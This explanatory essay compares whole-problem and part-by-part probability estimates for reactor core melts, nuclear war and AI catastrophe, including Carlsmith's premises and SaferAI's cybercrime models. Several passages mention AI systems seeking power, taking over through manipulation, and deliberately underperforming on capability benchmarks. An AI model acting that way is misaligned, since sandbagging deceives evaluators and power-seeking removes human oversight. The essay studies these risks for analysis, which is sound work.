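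Even good data would leave the correlation uncertain. Suppose researchers compare the two judgements on thirty events with known frequencies and find a correlation of 0.5. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true correlation would be about 0.17 to 0.73. With s1 = 1 and s2 = 2, the answer in the main example could be anywhere from 17 to 25 percent. To apply the measured correlation to a catastrophe, we would also have to assume that experts make similar errors about unprecedented events and the test events. That assumption is easier to defend if the test events also had low probabilities and several interdependent factors.

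## What happened when reactors and nuclear war were assessed both ways?

Nuclear reactors offer the nearest thing to a test of these methods on a real catastrophe. In 1975 American engineers used the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators to calculate the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. Later operating experience showed where their calculation was weak. Analysts have tried similar calculations for nuclear war, but with far less experience to check them against.

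### Calculating the chance of a core melt

In 1957 American officials published an estimate of the worst harm a reactor accident could cause, but thought it impossible to say how likely one was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, attempts to estimate the probability had given wildly inconsistent results. One official supported a new attempt but wondered whether they dared make it before they knew how.

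Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the new attempt, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took about 60 people three years. They looked for every event that might start an accident, such as a burst cooling pipe, and drew an *event tree* showing what could happen next as each safety system worked or failed. For each safety system they drew a *fault tree*, which works backwards from the system's failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

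The trees apply the chain rule. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, this sequence melts the core once in 100,000 years. Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of the sequences they had found and got about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They thought the true figure might be up to five times higher or lower.

The operating record at the time was too short to confirm this. Reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without a core melt. But even if the true chance of a core melt had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, there would have been an 82 percent chance of no core melt in that time.

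The team relied on engineers' judgement where they had no data, but only for single steps. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) point out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that nobody gave a holistic judgement of the chance of a core melt. So the team's study can't show whether an expert's overall figure would have been better or worse than the calculation.

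Lewis and colleagues defended using judgement for the steps. They compared it to betting on horses, where the final odds agree closely with the results over many races. The comparison suits a valve that engineers have often seen fail, but not the bursting of a reactor's main pressure vessel, which none of them had seen. The reviewers advised extra caution wherever a result depended on such a judgement.

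### The square-root method

Rasmussen's team knew that one cause could disable several devices at once, but they had few records of such failures. They therefore calculated two limits and took a value between them. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, set out the formulas. Suppose that each of two devices fails with probability p. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability p². If one failure always accompanies the other, both fail with probability p, which is the upper Fréchet bound. The team usually took the *geometric mean* of these limits, which is the square root of their product:

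√(p² × p) = p × √p.

By the multiplication rule, the probability that the second device fails once the first has failed must be √p. The method therefore assumes that more reliable devices are also less dependent, as the table shows.

| Chance that one device fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, square-root method | Implied chance that the second fails if the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
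| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% |

There is no reason floods or careless maintenance would make this true. Engineers who estimated the same quantity from records, as the beta factor, got values between 10 and 20 percent for six types of component. Samanta and Mitra conclude that the square-root method increasingly underestimates shared failures as the devices become more reliable.

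The best-known example concerns three neighbouring control rods, which operators insert into a reactor to stop the chain reaction. A single rod fails to insert about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts, which Rasmussen's team took as the lower limit. For the upper limit, the team assumed that 1 percent of single failures involve all three rods, which gives one in a million. It published the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower limit absurd and saw no reason to think that the truth lay midway between the limits on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the same limits is about one in two million, 500 times the published figure.

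The team justified the geometric mean by assuming a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. The geometric mean is the median of this distribution, but an analyst who wants to know how often something will happen needs the mean. If the limits are the 5th and 95th percentiles, which is how Samanta and Mitra treat such limits, the mean is about seven in a million, which is almost 7,000 times the median and higher than the upper limit.

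Critics attacked the square-root method more than any other calculation in the study, partly because it was precise enough to prove wrong. Lewis and colleagues didn't think it affected the final result more than the study's other assumptions did. They thought the log-normal curve was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or three for most of the ordinary data.

### What the reviewers could and couldn't correct

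The seven reviewers included earlier critics and defenders of the study. They called its method sound and recommended using it more widely. But they couldn't tell whether its estimate of the chance of a core melt was too high or too low, and were certain only that the estimate's range of error was too narrow. Their chairman, the physicist Harold Lewis, said the same on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*.

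The reviewers found errors in both directions. The study left out operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as operators did at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 when a fire disabled much of its safety equipment. This omission made the calculated danger too high, though weak treatment of failures with a shared cause may have made it too low. The team had also dismissed fires, earthquakes and accidents that people start as negligible, which didn't convince the reviewers. And it had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about a hundred. One of the two had an automatic pump control that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely, but many other plants lacked one.

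No list of accident sequences can be complete in a mathematical sense, so the reviewers asked analysts for reasonable assurance that anything they left out was small. Frank von Hippel, one of the seven reviewers, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that core melts were far rarer than experience had already established.

However, a single event could correct an estimated probability. During a test at a German reactor of American design, operators found that the system for inserting the control rods didn't work. The NRC's staff had records of 659 reactor-years, so they estimated that such a failure occurs about once every 660 reactor-years. With monthly tests, the system would stay broken for two weeks on average before anyone noticed. The chance that it is broken when the reactor needs it is therefore about 1/660 × 1/26, or 6 in 100,000, which was four to five times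 the study's figure.

In a January 1979 statement on the review, the NRC (1979) said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, as quoted by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. But EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study had probably overstated the danger of reactors, and that any understatement was by less than a factor of four.

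### What operating experience added

Ten weeks after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A pump fault shut the reactor down, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, human error and disturbances like the pump fault as important sources of danger. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't give these findings enough priority.

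The operators also discovered, eight minutes into the accident, that two valves supplying backup cooling water were closed. The study had included a very similar mistake. Samanta and Mitra describe its example of an operator who tests several backup pumps in turn and leaves all their valves closed. The same person follows the same procedure each time, so the mistakes aren't independent. This makes the study's record look better than the dispute over its total would suggest, because it was more successful at identifying routes to an accident than at estimating how often one would occur.

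In 1982 J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka, working for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, estimated the frequency of core damage from near misses. They reviewed the reports that American plants filed from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 *precursors*, events that could have damaged a core if more had gone wrong. For each precursor, they estimated the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Suppose there were ten precursors in 400 reactor-years, each with a 1 percent chance of leading to core damage. We would expect 0.1 damaged cores in that time, or one in 4,000 reactor-years.

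Unlike calculating everything from parts, this method starts with a precursor that has already happened, with whatever dependence caused it, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate that part of the chain. The first result was far higher than the 1975 figure, as the table shows. The table also includes estimates from *NUREG-1150*, the NRC's 1990 successor to the Reactor Safety Study, for the two plants that Rasmussen's team had examined.

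| Estimate | Chance of core melt or core damage, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Precursors from 1969–79 | between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 |
| Precursors from 1980–81 | about 1 in 6,000 |
| NUREG-1150, Surry plant, equipment failures and errors only | 1 in 25,000 |
| NUREG-1150, Peach Bottom plant, equipment failures and errors only | about 1 in 220,000 |

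The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations objected that the first precursor estimate was much too high. Such estimates depend heavily on a few serious events, and on how likely the analyst thinks operators were to recover from them. Analysts can also count the same danger twice. If 100 precursors each carry a 1 percent chance of core damage, the expected number of damaged cores is one. If one of the 100 does end in damage, an analyst who counts it as a full accident and the other 99 as 1 percent each gets 1.99, almost twice the correct number.

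American commercial reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one core melt. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average core-melt rate is about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year. The 1975 figure is within this range. The first precursor estimate is outside it, but it described the plants of the 1970s and may have been right for them. Their owners changed equipment and training after Three Mile Island.

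For NUREG-1150, the NRC used formal elicitation on questions that neither data nor computer models could settle, such as how much pressure a containment building can withstand. After criticism of the first draft's informal approach, the NRC assembled panels of specialists from different organisations. The specialists learned about common errors in judging probabilities, studied the evidence, and divided each question into parts as they found useful. Interviewers then questioned them separately and recorded their reasons, and analysts averaged their probability distributions with equal weights.

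The experts still judged parts of the problem, and the model combined their judgements, with their disagreements still visible in the results. At Peach Bottom, the average estimates for core damage from earthquakes differed by a factor of about 25, depending on which of two groups of earthquake specialists the analysts relied on. The analysts estimated that fires alone were about four times as dangerous as all the equipment failures and errors in the table, which supports the reviewers' doubts about calling fires negligible.

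So modelling reduced some of the disagreement about reactors, and experience corrected the models. This was possible because about a hundred similar plants were running, mechanics kept records of which parts failed, and the law required owners to report near misses. Engineers could also act on what they learned. At one of the two plants in the 1975 study, the largest single contributor to the estimated probability of a core melt was a fault involving check valves, which stop water flowing backwards, and by 1978 the industry had dealt with it wherever it applied.

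### Nuclear war as a whole and from its parts

For nuclear war we have holistic judgements, but they're hard to test. In the Lugar survey, specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 16 percent within five years and 29 percent within ten, on average. If the danger is constant, 16 percent over five years implies 29 percent over ten, so the averages were coherent, though they may still have been wrong. No attack happened in those ten years. The chance of that was 71 percent if the survey's average was right, and 90 percent if the true ten-year risk was 10 percent.

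Scouras questions the validity of all the published estimates because they rest on either intuition or very simple analysis. In Scouras's book, Booker also criticises asking a single expert about the whole danger. The resulting figure doesn't show what the expert considered or how much another expert's answer would have differed. The Lugar survey avoided only the second problem, by asking many people.

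Hellman's estimate of 0.2 to 1 percent a year rests on very few events. Three possible triggers in fifty years are consistent with a true rate of 1.2 to 17.5 percent a year. One of the three led to a crisis, which is consistent with a true chance of about 1 to 91 percent that a trigger does so. Multiplying the lowest values by his lowest figure for escalation gives an annual chance of nuclear use of about 1 in 100,000, while using the highest of each gives about 8 percent. All three numbers are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the record alone is only weak evidence against either result.

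Hellman saw his calculation as a beginning and proposed that leading scientific and engineering bodies study the question properly. Scouras says his conversations with Hellman, which began in 2008, led to his own book.

Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett made a more complete model in 2018. They described 14 scenarios for the start of a nuclear war. These differ, for example, in whether a conventional war comes first, whether a state intends to strike first or is responding to a false alarm, and whether a terrorist explosion sets off the exchange. In principle, the probabilities of such scenarios add up to the total probability of nuclear war, as long as no war is counted twice. They also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, and presented the model and the incidents as a first step towards an overall probability.

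### Why near misses tell us less about war

When a reactor loses one pump, engineers can use maintenance records to estimate the chance that the next pump will fail. For the sixty incidents that could have led to nuclear war, the chance of the remaining safeguard failing is much harder to estimate, because in most of them that safeguard was somebody's decision.

During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Firing it required the consent of three officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface instead. Suppose each officer had an even chance of agreeing to fire. The chance that all three agreed would then be 1 in 8 if they decided independently, and 1 in 2 if they always decided alike. The square-root method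 would give 1 in 4.

All three officers were in the same submarine under the same depth charges, so independence is implausible. But Arkhipov did disagree, so complete dependence is wrong too. We have no records of other officers in that position that we could use to estimate how much the three decisions depended on each other, or to check whether an even chance is close to correct for any of them. Only knowing more about the men would narrow the range, and some of what an analyst would want to know was never written down.

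The incident also became public only in 2002, forty years later. Scouras uses it to show how wrong people can be about where the danger lies. Cold War planners concentrated on a deliberate surprise attack, but he thinks accidents, false alarms and misunderstandings were arguably more likely to lead to nuclear use. An expert in 1970 would have been lucky to give the right overall probability, and would have missed some of the most important factors when listing them.

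### Combining four approaches to deterrence

Scouras asked specialists to examine four ways of estimating the chance that deterrence will fail: historical case studies, expert elicitation, probabilistic risk assessment, and complex systems theory.

In her chapter on combining such knowledge, Booker compares deterrence with conventional explosives, nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful because the four can be tested to different degrees. Engineers can set off explosives repeatedly. They can test a reactor's parts, but they can't repeatedly melt down full-sized reactors to collect data. The United States exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices in tests until 1992 and has since relied on experiments and computer models. Nobody can test deterrence by trying to start a war.

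Edward Toton and Scouras develop the complex-systems argument in another chapter. In a complex system, many parts influence and adapt to each other, so the whole may behave very differently from what we would expect after studying each part separately. A small incident may have no effect in one year and start a war in another, because the state of the system has changed.

This is a serious objection to treating a nuclear crisis like a row of pumps, but it doesn't refute the chain rule. The conditional probabilities change before anyone can measure them. Scouras notes that India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, that North Korea built a small arsenal, and that the threat from Russia became serious again after a decade in which Americans largely dismissed it. A rate from 1960 to 2010 therefore averages over periods with very different conditions.

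For the same reason, he rejects describing nuclear danger as an expected number of attacks per decade. The first attack would change the chance of a second, whereas a broken valve in one reactor doesn't normally change how often valves break elsewhere.

The table compares what analysts need for the two hazards.

| What the analyst needs | Reactors | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | About 100 American plants | A few rivalries, all different |
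| Failure rates for the parts | Tests and maintenance records | Some tests of equipment, but no rates for leaders' decisions |
| Reports of near misses | Owners must report them | Governments may keep them secret for decades |
| Parts that don't react to the analysis | Equipment doesn't, though operators and owners may | Rivals change their plans |

Some of these obstacles are missing data, and governments could supply some of it by releasing old records of false alarms, comparing records with former enemies, and letting analysts study how often warning systems fail. Better questioning of experts would also help, since the Lugar respondents gave no reasons for their figures. Historians could work through the 60 incidents and ask separate panels how close each came to causing war.

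The last row of the table is a different kind of obstacle, because a rival country can adapt to a safety measure in a way that the check valves couldn't when the industry fixed them. If one country builds missile defences to reduce its danger, its rival may build more missiles or plan to fire them sooner. The rival's response depends on what it thinks the first country intends, so a probability measured before the change may no longer apply after it. More data on past crises can show how leaders have responded to each other, but future leaders may respond differently. Even if experts can agree on a coherent set of numbers, they therefore can't check whether those numbers are right.

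Scouras concludes that people must make the final judgement, using the results of all four approaches. This is sensible if no formula is reliable enough to replace their judgement. But that judgement would still be holistic, with the weaknesses psychologists have found in such judgements. They could at least record an overall figure before seeing the calculations and another afterwards, so that others can see what changed their minds.

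### Asking smaller questions

Congress ordered a study of risk analysis for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, partly because of Hellman's proposal. Scouras served on the National Academies committee that conducted it and published reports in 2023 and 2024. The reports find that narrower questions are easier to analyze than the overall risk of nuclear war. For instance, analysts can study how often satellites falsely detect a missile launch, as a Soviet one did in 1983 because of sunlight. This is much closer to the reactor engineers' work on valves than to the question in the Lugar survey. The answer would be one conditional probability among many, but a government could use it to decide whether to improve its satellites.

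In 2020, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed how researchers had estimated the probability of *existential hazards*, which threaten humanity's survival. They compared the methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and value to policymakers, and reached the related conclusion that none was best for every purpose. They were more critical of how people used the methods, because researchers often repeated figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available.

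Baum replied that the easier of the ten methods they had reviewed generally gave worse results. A survey of overall opinions takes an afternoon, while the Reactor Safety Study took 70 person-years and still had serious faults. Nobody has yet put comparable effort into estimating the probability of nuclear war, so the poor quality of present estimates is only weak evidence that good ones are impossible.

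Baum also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability of the whole catastrophe. They need it when a measure is expensive, or when reducing one danger increases another. If a measure reduces the danger at little cost and creates no new one, a government can adopt it whether the annual chance of war is 0.1 percent or 1 percent. Similarly, the industry didn't have to know whether the 1 in 20,000 figure was right before it fixed the check valves.

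## How far have AI risk models joined the two?

No AI system has taken control from humanity, so every number in a model of such a takeover comes from judgement. People have estimated the danger both as a whole and from its parts. Since 2025, some analysts have also modelled smaller dangers for which some records exist, such as AI-assisted cybercrime.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, whose model Froolow later adapted, split the danger of an AI takeover by 2070 into six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

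| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
| People will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
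| They will go on to disempower humanity permanently | 40% |
| This will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's premise probabilities is about 5 percent. In 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10 percent. For the product to match, the probability of at least one premise must also rise, but the overall figure alone doesn't show which. Raising the third from 40 to 80 percent would be enough, and would mean that safe systems are harder to build than he had thought. Raising the fifth from 40 to 80 percent would also be enough, but would mean that unsafe systems are harder to stop.

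The modellers who doubted whether anyone could merge an inside view with an outside view in a deep way turned Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model. Users can enter their own six probabilities or choose those of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' answers implied a median danger of about 9 percent, but the results varied greatly between reviewers. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to divide the question in Carlsmith's way. They may well have had an overall view of the danger that they couldn't express through the six premises.

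The modellers also tested what happens when users are unsure of their six numbers. Starting from Carlsmith's figures, they replaced each number with a distribution and gradually widened the distributions. The median result fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, but the mean hardly moved. If we instead assume that humanity survives only when six things all go right, greater uncertainty makes catastrophe look more likely. They concluded that the falling median, like the many low results in Froolow's essay, is no reason to feel safer.

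For the outside view, they used historical comparisons, such as how often past predictions of disaster or revolutionary technology came true, and an analogy between advanced AI and a new species that displaces an old one. Users judge how strongly these considerations suggest a catastrophe and how much weight they deserve. If the premises give 9 percent and the outside view gives 1 percent, a user who trusts the premises three times as much gets a weighted average of 7 percent, while a user who trusts both equally gets 5 percent.

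The modellers found the two views hard to merge because the views start from different concepts. They also couldn't count the arguments on each side, since many arguments share assumptions. After the user has averaged the two views and settled on 5 percent, the probabilities of the six premises still multiply to 9 percent. To make the whole set coherent, the user has to lower some of those probabilities, but the comparisons don't show which. The analogy with a new species, for example, gives no evidence about whether people will have incentives to build dangerous systems, so it can't be used to correct any single premise.

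In a later discussion of the model, research fellows found some premises hard to judge even one at a time. The third premise can be true while some companies build safe systems and use them for defence. An expert must therefore estimate the fourth by averaging over scenarios with such defenders, scenarios with early warnings, and scenarios where one system takes over before anyone can respond. The fellows also thought $1 trillion of damage was an odd stage to require, because an AI system might take over quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure. If so, the model leaves out a route to catastrophe, and the product of its probabilities is too low.

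### Two groups that stayed apart

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions) estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among the specialists and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. Their estimates remained far apart after months of discussion, although the two groups agreed on many quantitative predictions about AI progress.

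This pattern need not involve an error in probability, because people can agree about several factors and still disagree about how those factors lead to a catastrophe. Many superforecasters doubted the whole argument more than any single step. They thought abstract arguments with many steps often turn out to be wrong in unexpected ways. Ord and colleagues' formula can express this doubt. A superforecaster who gave the specialists' reasoning a one-in-eight chance of being sound, and saw almost no danger if it was unsound, would put the danger at about 0.38 percent.

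An analyst could still combine the medians, which gives 1.7 percent with a linear pool and 1.1 percent with a logarithmic pool. But combining them doesn't resolve the two groups' disagreement about whether the superforecasters' general doubt is justified.

### SaferAI's six steps

The nonprofit SaferAI has worked on narrower dangers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, with cybercrime as the main example.

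They first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are realistic and cover different ways AI could help attackers. They then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year.

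| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts by each attacker per year | 20 | 24 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per successful attempt | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $20.7 million |

Each factor rises by only a fifth, but the damage more than doubles. Someone who judged the scenario as a whole might easily miss this.

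The third step is to estimate the "without AI" column from crime statistics, case histories and expert review. In the fourth, the analysts choose *indicators* of what an AI system can do, usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. In the fifth, they arrange a benchmark's problems by difficulty and ask experts, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system is to write working malware if a given problem is the hardest the system can reliably solve. The experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. They give a lowest and highest plausible value as well as a best guess.

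Finally, a *Monte Carlo* simulation combines random draws from the experts' ranges, as in Froolow's essay, to produce a distribution of expected damage instead of a single figure.

This method still uses holistic judgement within individual steps. Murray and colleagues warn that splitting a step too finely can make the result worse. Someone judging whether a state's hackers will get into a network can allow for many routes without listing them, but a detailed chain includes only the routes the analyst thought of. Experts estimating very small parts may also each imagine a different attack, in which case multiplying their estimates doesn't give the probability of any real attack. The analysts therefore stop splitting when they think an expert's impression of the larger step is more reliable. Reactor specialists made the same kind of judgement for NUREG-1150. Nobody in either case combined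 the model's total with a separate judgement of the whole danger.

### How the method treats dependence

The analysts ask experts for the probability of each step given that the step before it has succeeded, but the chain rule requires the probability given that *all* the earlier steps have succeeded. These probabilities are equal if no step can succeed until every earlier one has, and experts may well assume this when they answer.

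If a step's chance of success depends on more than the outcome of the step before it, conditioning only on that outcome gives a result that is too low, though not by much. Suppose an attack has six steps. Half of all targets are weak, and each step succeeds against them 90 percent of the time. The other half are strong, and each step succeeds against them 10 percent of the time. The true chance that all six steps succeed is 27 percent. Conditioning each step only on the previous one gives 19 percent, while treating the steps as independent gives 1.6 percent, so conditioning on the previous step captures most of the effect of the dependence.

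Each run of the simulation also uses one expert's answers for all the factors. This avoids mixing different people's answers, which a reader had criticised in Froolow's essay.

Murray and colleagues leave out other kinds of dependence. They decided against copulas for simplicity, and they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they expect easier crimes to attract more criminals. Suppose AI is equally likely to make an attack easy, with 200 attackers who each succeed 10 percent of the time, or to leave it hard, with 50 who each succeed 2 percent of the time. If each attacker tries once, the average number of successes is 10.5. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 7.5.

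A larger shared error could come from the benchmarks. If testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system deliberately does badly on the tests, the estimates for every scenario will be too low. Murray and colleagues think this possibility would outweigh every other factor in the model if it were included.

### Nine kinds of cyber attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It builds each attack from the 14 kinds of step in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, leaving out any the scenario doesn't need. The two benchmarks it uses, Cybench and BountyBench, each contain 40 problems in breaking into or defending software.

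The researchers approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The work was so slow that the nine assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario has ten factors, and estimating each at five levels of AI ability requires 50 best guesses per person, each with a range and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to answer as five different security experts. A human specialist then checked its answers for implausible ones.

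In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, with the largest increase in phishing. The phishing result needs some caution because neither benchmark tests how well an AI system can deceive people, a gap the researchers acknowledge.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell. The language model's stated reason was that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But the researchers think the fall also comes partly from the ranges it gave. For quantities such as damage, they use a distribution whose mean is

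(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6.

Suppose the estimate without AI has a best guess of 4 and a range from 1 to 31, so that the mean is 8. If the language model raises the best guess to 5 but gives a range from 3 to 7, the mean drops to 5, and the danger appears to fall even though the best guess has risen.

For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the researchers could compare the language model with the nine specialists. The two differed by less than 6 percent on average in their estimates of the chance that a step succeeds. But the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. If three estimates are each 70 percent lower, their product is lower by a factor of 37. So despite the close agreement about the steps of an attack, the specialists' estimates of the total increase in damage were much higher, in places by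 more than a factor of ten.

The specialists weren't always consistent either. One gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having ignored that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for other experts to correct.

### What the totals were checked against

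The SaferAI researchers ran several checks on their estimates. In one, they secretly replaced three of a scenario's twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, with false ones. They sent all twelve to a security expert, who objected to the three false ones. This is encouraging, but it was a single test with one person, and a wrong probability can still look plausible. The researchers also compared the language model's answers with those of human experts and tested whether its estimates rose as the benchmark problems became harder.

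None of these checks compares a scenario's total with an expert's separate judgement of the same total. This comparison would be fairly easy to add. Before seeing the factors, each specialist could estimate the yearly damage from ransomware with and without AI. If the same people did this for several scenarios, the researchers would learn how much the two totals usually differ and in which direction. To learn which is more accurate, they would also need reliable records of the damage.

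Such records may be hard to obtain. Criminals don't publish their failures and many victims keep quiet, so different sources give very different values for the same statistic. AI systems and crime figures also change together, so it is hard to tell how much of a rise in crime is due to AI. Murray and colleagues therefore see more promise in controlled trials comparing people with and without AI help. They want to publish their predictions before the trials take place.

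### Questions from a 2026 workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop with 22 experts, is the fullest account so far of what these models lack. It compares SaferAI's method with a proposal by Jackson, Raman and others to use larger Bayesian networks. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but the two approaches describe different things.

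| | SaferAI's scenarios | Larger Bayesian networks |
|---|---|---|
| What the model covers | One type of attack at a time | Attackers, AI abilities and defences together |
| Main result | Expected damage per year | Probability of crossing a limit set in advance |
| Defences | Fixed in the first models | Separate factors in the network |
| Main difficulty | Covering enough of the possible attacks | Probability tables that grow exponentially |

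Their results aren't interchangeable. An expected damage of $100 million a year could mean $100 million every year, or a 1 percent chance of $10 billion each year. If the government's limit is $1 billion, the annual chance of crossing it is zero in the first case and 1 percent in the second. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it has difficulty representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

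The workshop's participants found no settled way to combine the different kinds of evidence. Benchmarks show that an AI system has an ability, but not how often criminals will use it. Incident reports often don't record whether AI played a part. Experts can fill these gaps, but they need benchmarks and incidents to base their judgements on. Using language models as experts adds another problem, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

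Dependence between factors is another open problem. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But describing these links adds new numbers to the model, and some may be too uncertain to be worth including. The three-factor example had the same indeterminacy, and here experts may be unable to supply the missing numbers.

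The participants prefer to build several simple models and compare them. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but still point to the same safety measure as the one that would reduce it most, which is enough for many decisions. Jackson and colleagues cite weather forecasting, where analysts weight each model by how well it has predicted. An unprecedented catastrophe offers no past outcomes to test the models against, so the weights would again come from judgement. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they all rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

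Participants also warned that any set of scenarios covers only part of the danger, which means many of these models may give a lower bound. An expert's higher overall estimate could allow for the missing scenarios, but that allowance would need separate evidence, just as an allowance for a flawed calculation does.

Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can show a model of catastrophes is accurate until catastrophes happen, which the model is meant to help prevent. They suggest testing parts of the model instead. For example, researchers could ask novices to complete one step of an attack, give half of them AI help, and compare the success rates with the model's prediction. Jackson and colleagues also recommend checking how much the model's total changes when the uncertain inputs change. If it hardly changes, errors in those inputs matter less, but the total can still be wrong if the model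 omits a route to catastrophe.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, by calculating it from a well-tested theory, or by personal judgement. Extinction through AI has no past cases and no such theory, which leaves only personal judgement, and they don't think that justifies a government imposing burdens on people.

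They also doubt that anyone can show skill at forecasting such rare events. If there is no extinction, a forecast of 3 percent gets a Brier score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38 percent gets 0.00001. Both scores are almost perfect, although one forecaster thought the danger eight times as great. We could tell the two forecasts apart fairly well with a hundred independent dangers of the same kind, but we'll never have that many cases for extinction. The chance that none of the hundred happened would be 5 percent if the higher forecast were right and 68 percent if the lower one were.

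The argument is that such estimates can't be checked, which seems right for extinction. It applies equally to the tournament's medians and to the probability Carlsmith gets by multiplying six judgements, because multiplying judgements doesn't produce a measurement. It is weaker for ransomware, which happens often enough for analysts to compare at least some predictions with events.

One reply is that governments can't avoid acting on some view of the danger, even if they refuse to put a number on it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they favour policies worth adopting whether the risk is large or negligible, and that there are many of these. Baum made a similar point about nuclear war. The disagreement then matters mainly for measures with serious drawbacks, such as a long halt to AI development, which may be worthwhile if the risk is 3 percent but not if it is 0.38 percent.

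Murray and colleagues support publishing uncertain numbers for a different reason, because experts can then find exactly where they disagree. A prediction that AI will increase cybercrime "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, whereas someone who predicts a tenfold rise in damage has to reconsider if there is no visible change. This is a good reason to put numbers on the factors, but it doesn't show that the totals are accurate enough to justify a particular policy.

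### Ratings in words

AI developers usually report their overall judgement in words. In its September 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic gave a rating of "low" to the risk from misalignment, which means that the system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Developers' safety policies mostly set limits on what a system can do rather than on the probability of harm. Jackson and colleagues argue that phrases in these policies, such as "meaningful uplift", are too vague to enforce consistently. By contrast, the American aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

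A verbal rating almost never contradicts a calculation, because it could fit very different estimates. One reader may take "low" to mean one in a million and another one in fifty. If the developer gave even a rough range, such as less than 1 percent over the system's period of use, a calculated risk of 4 percent would contradict it, and one of the two would need revision.
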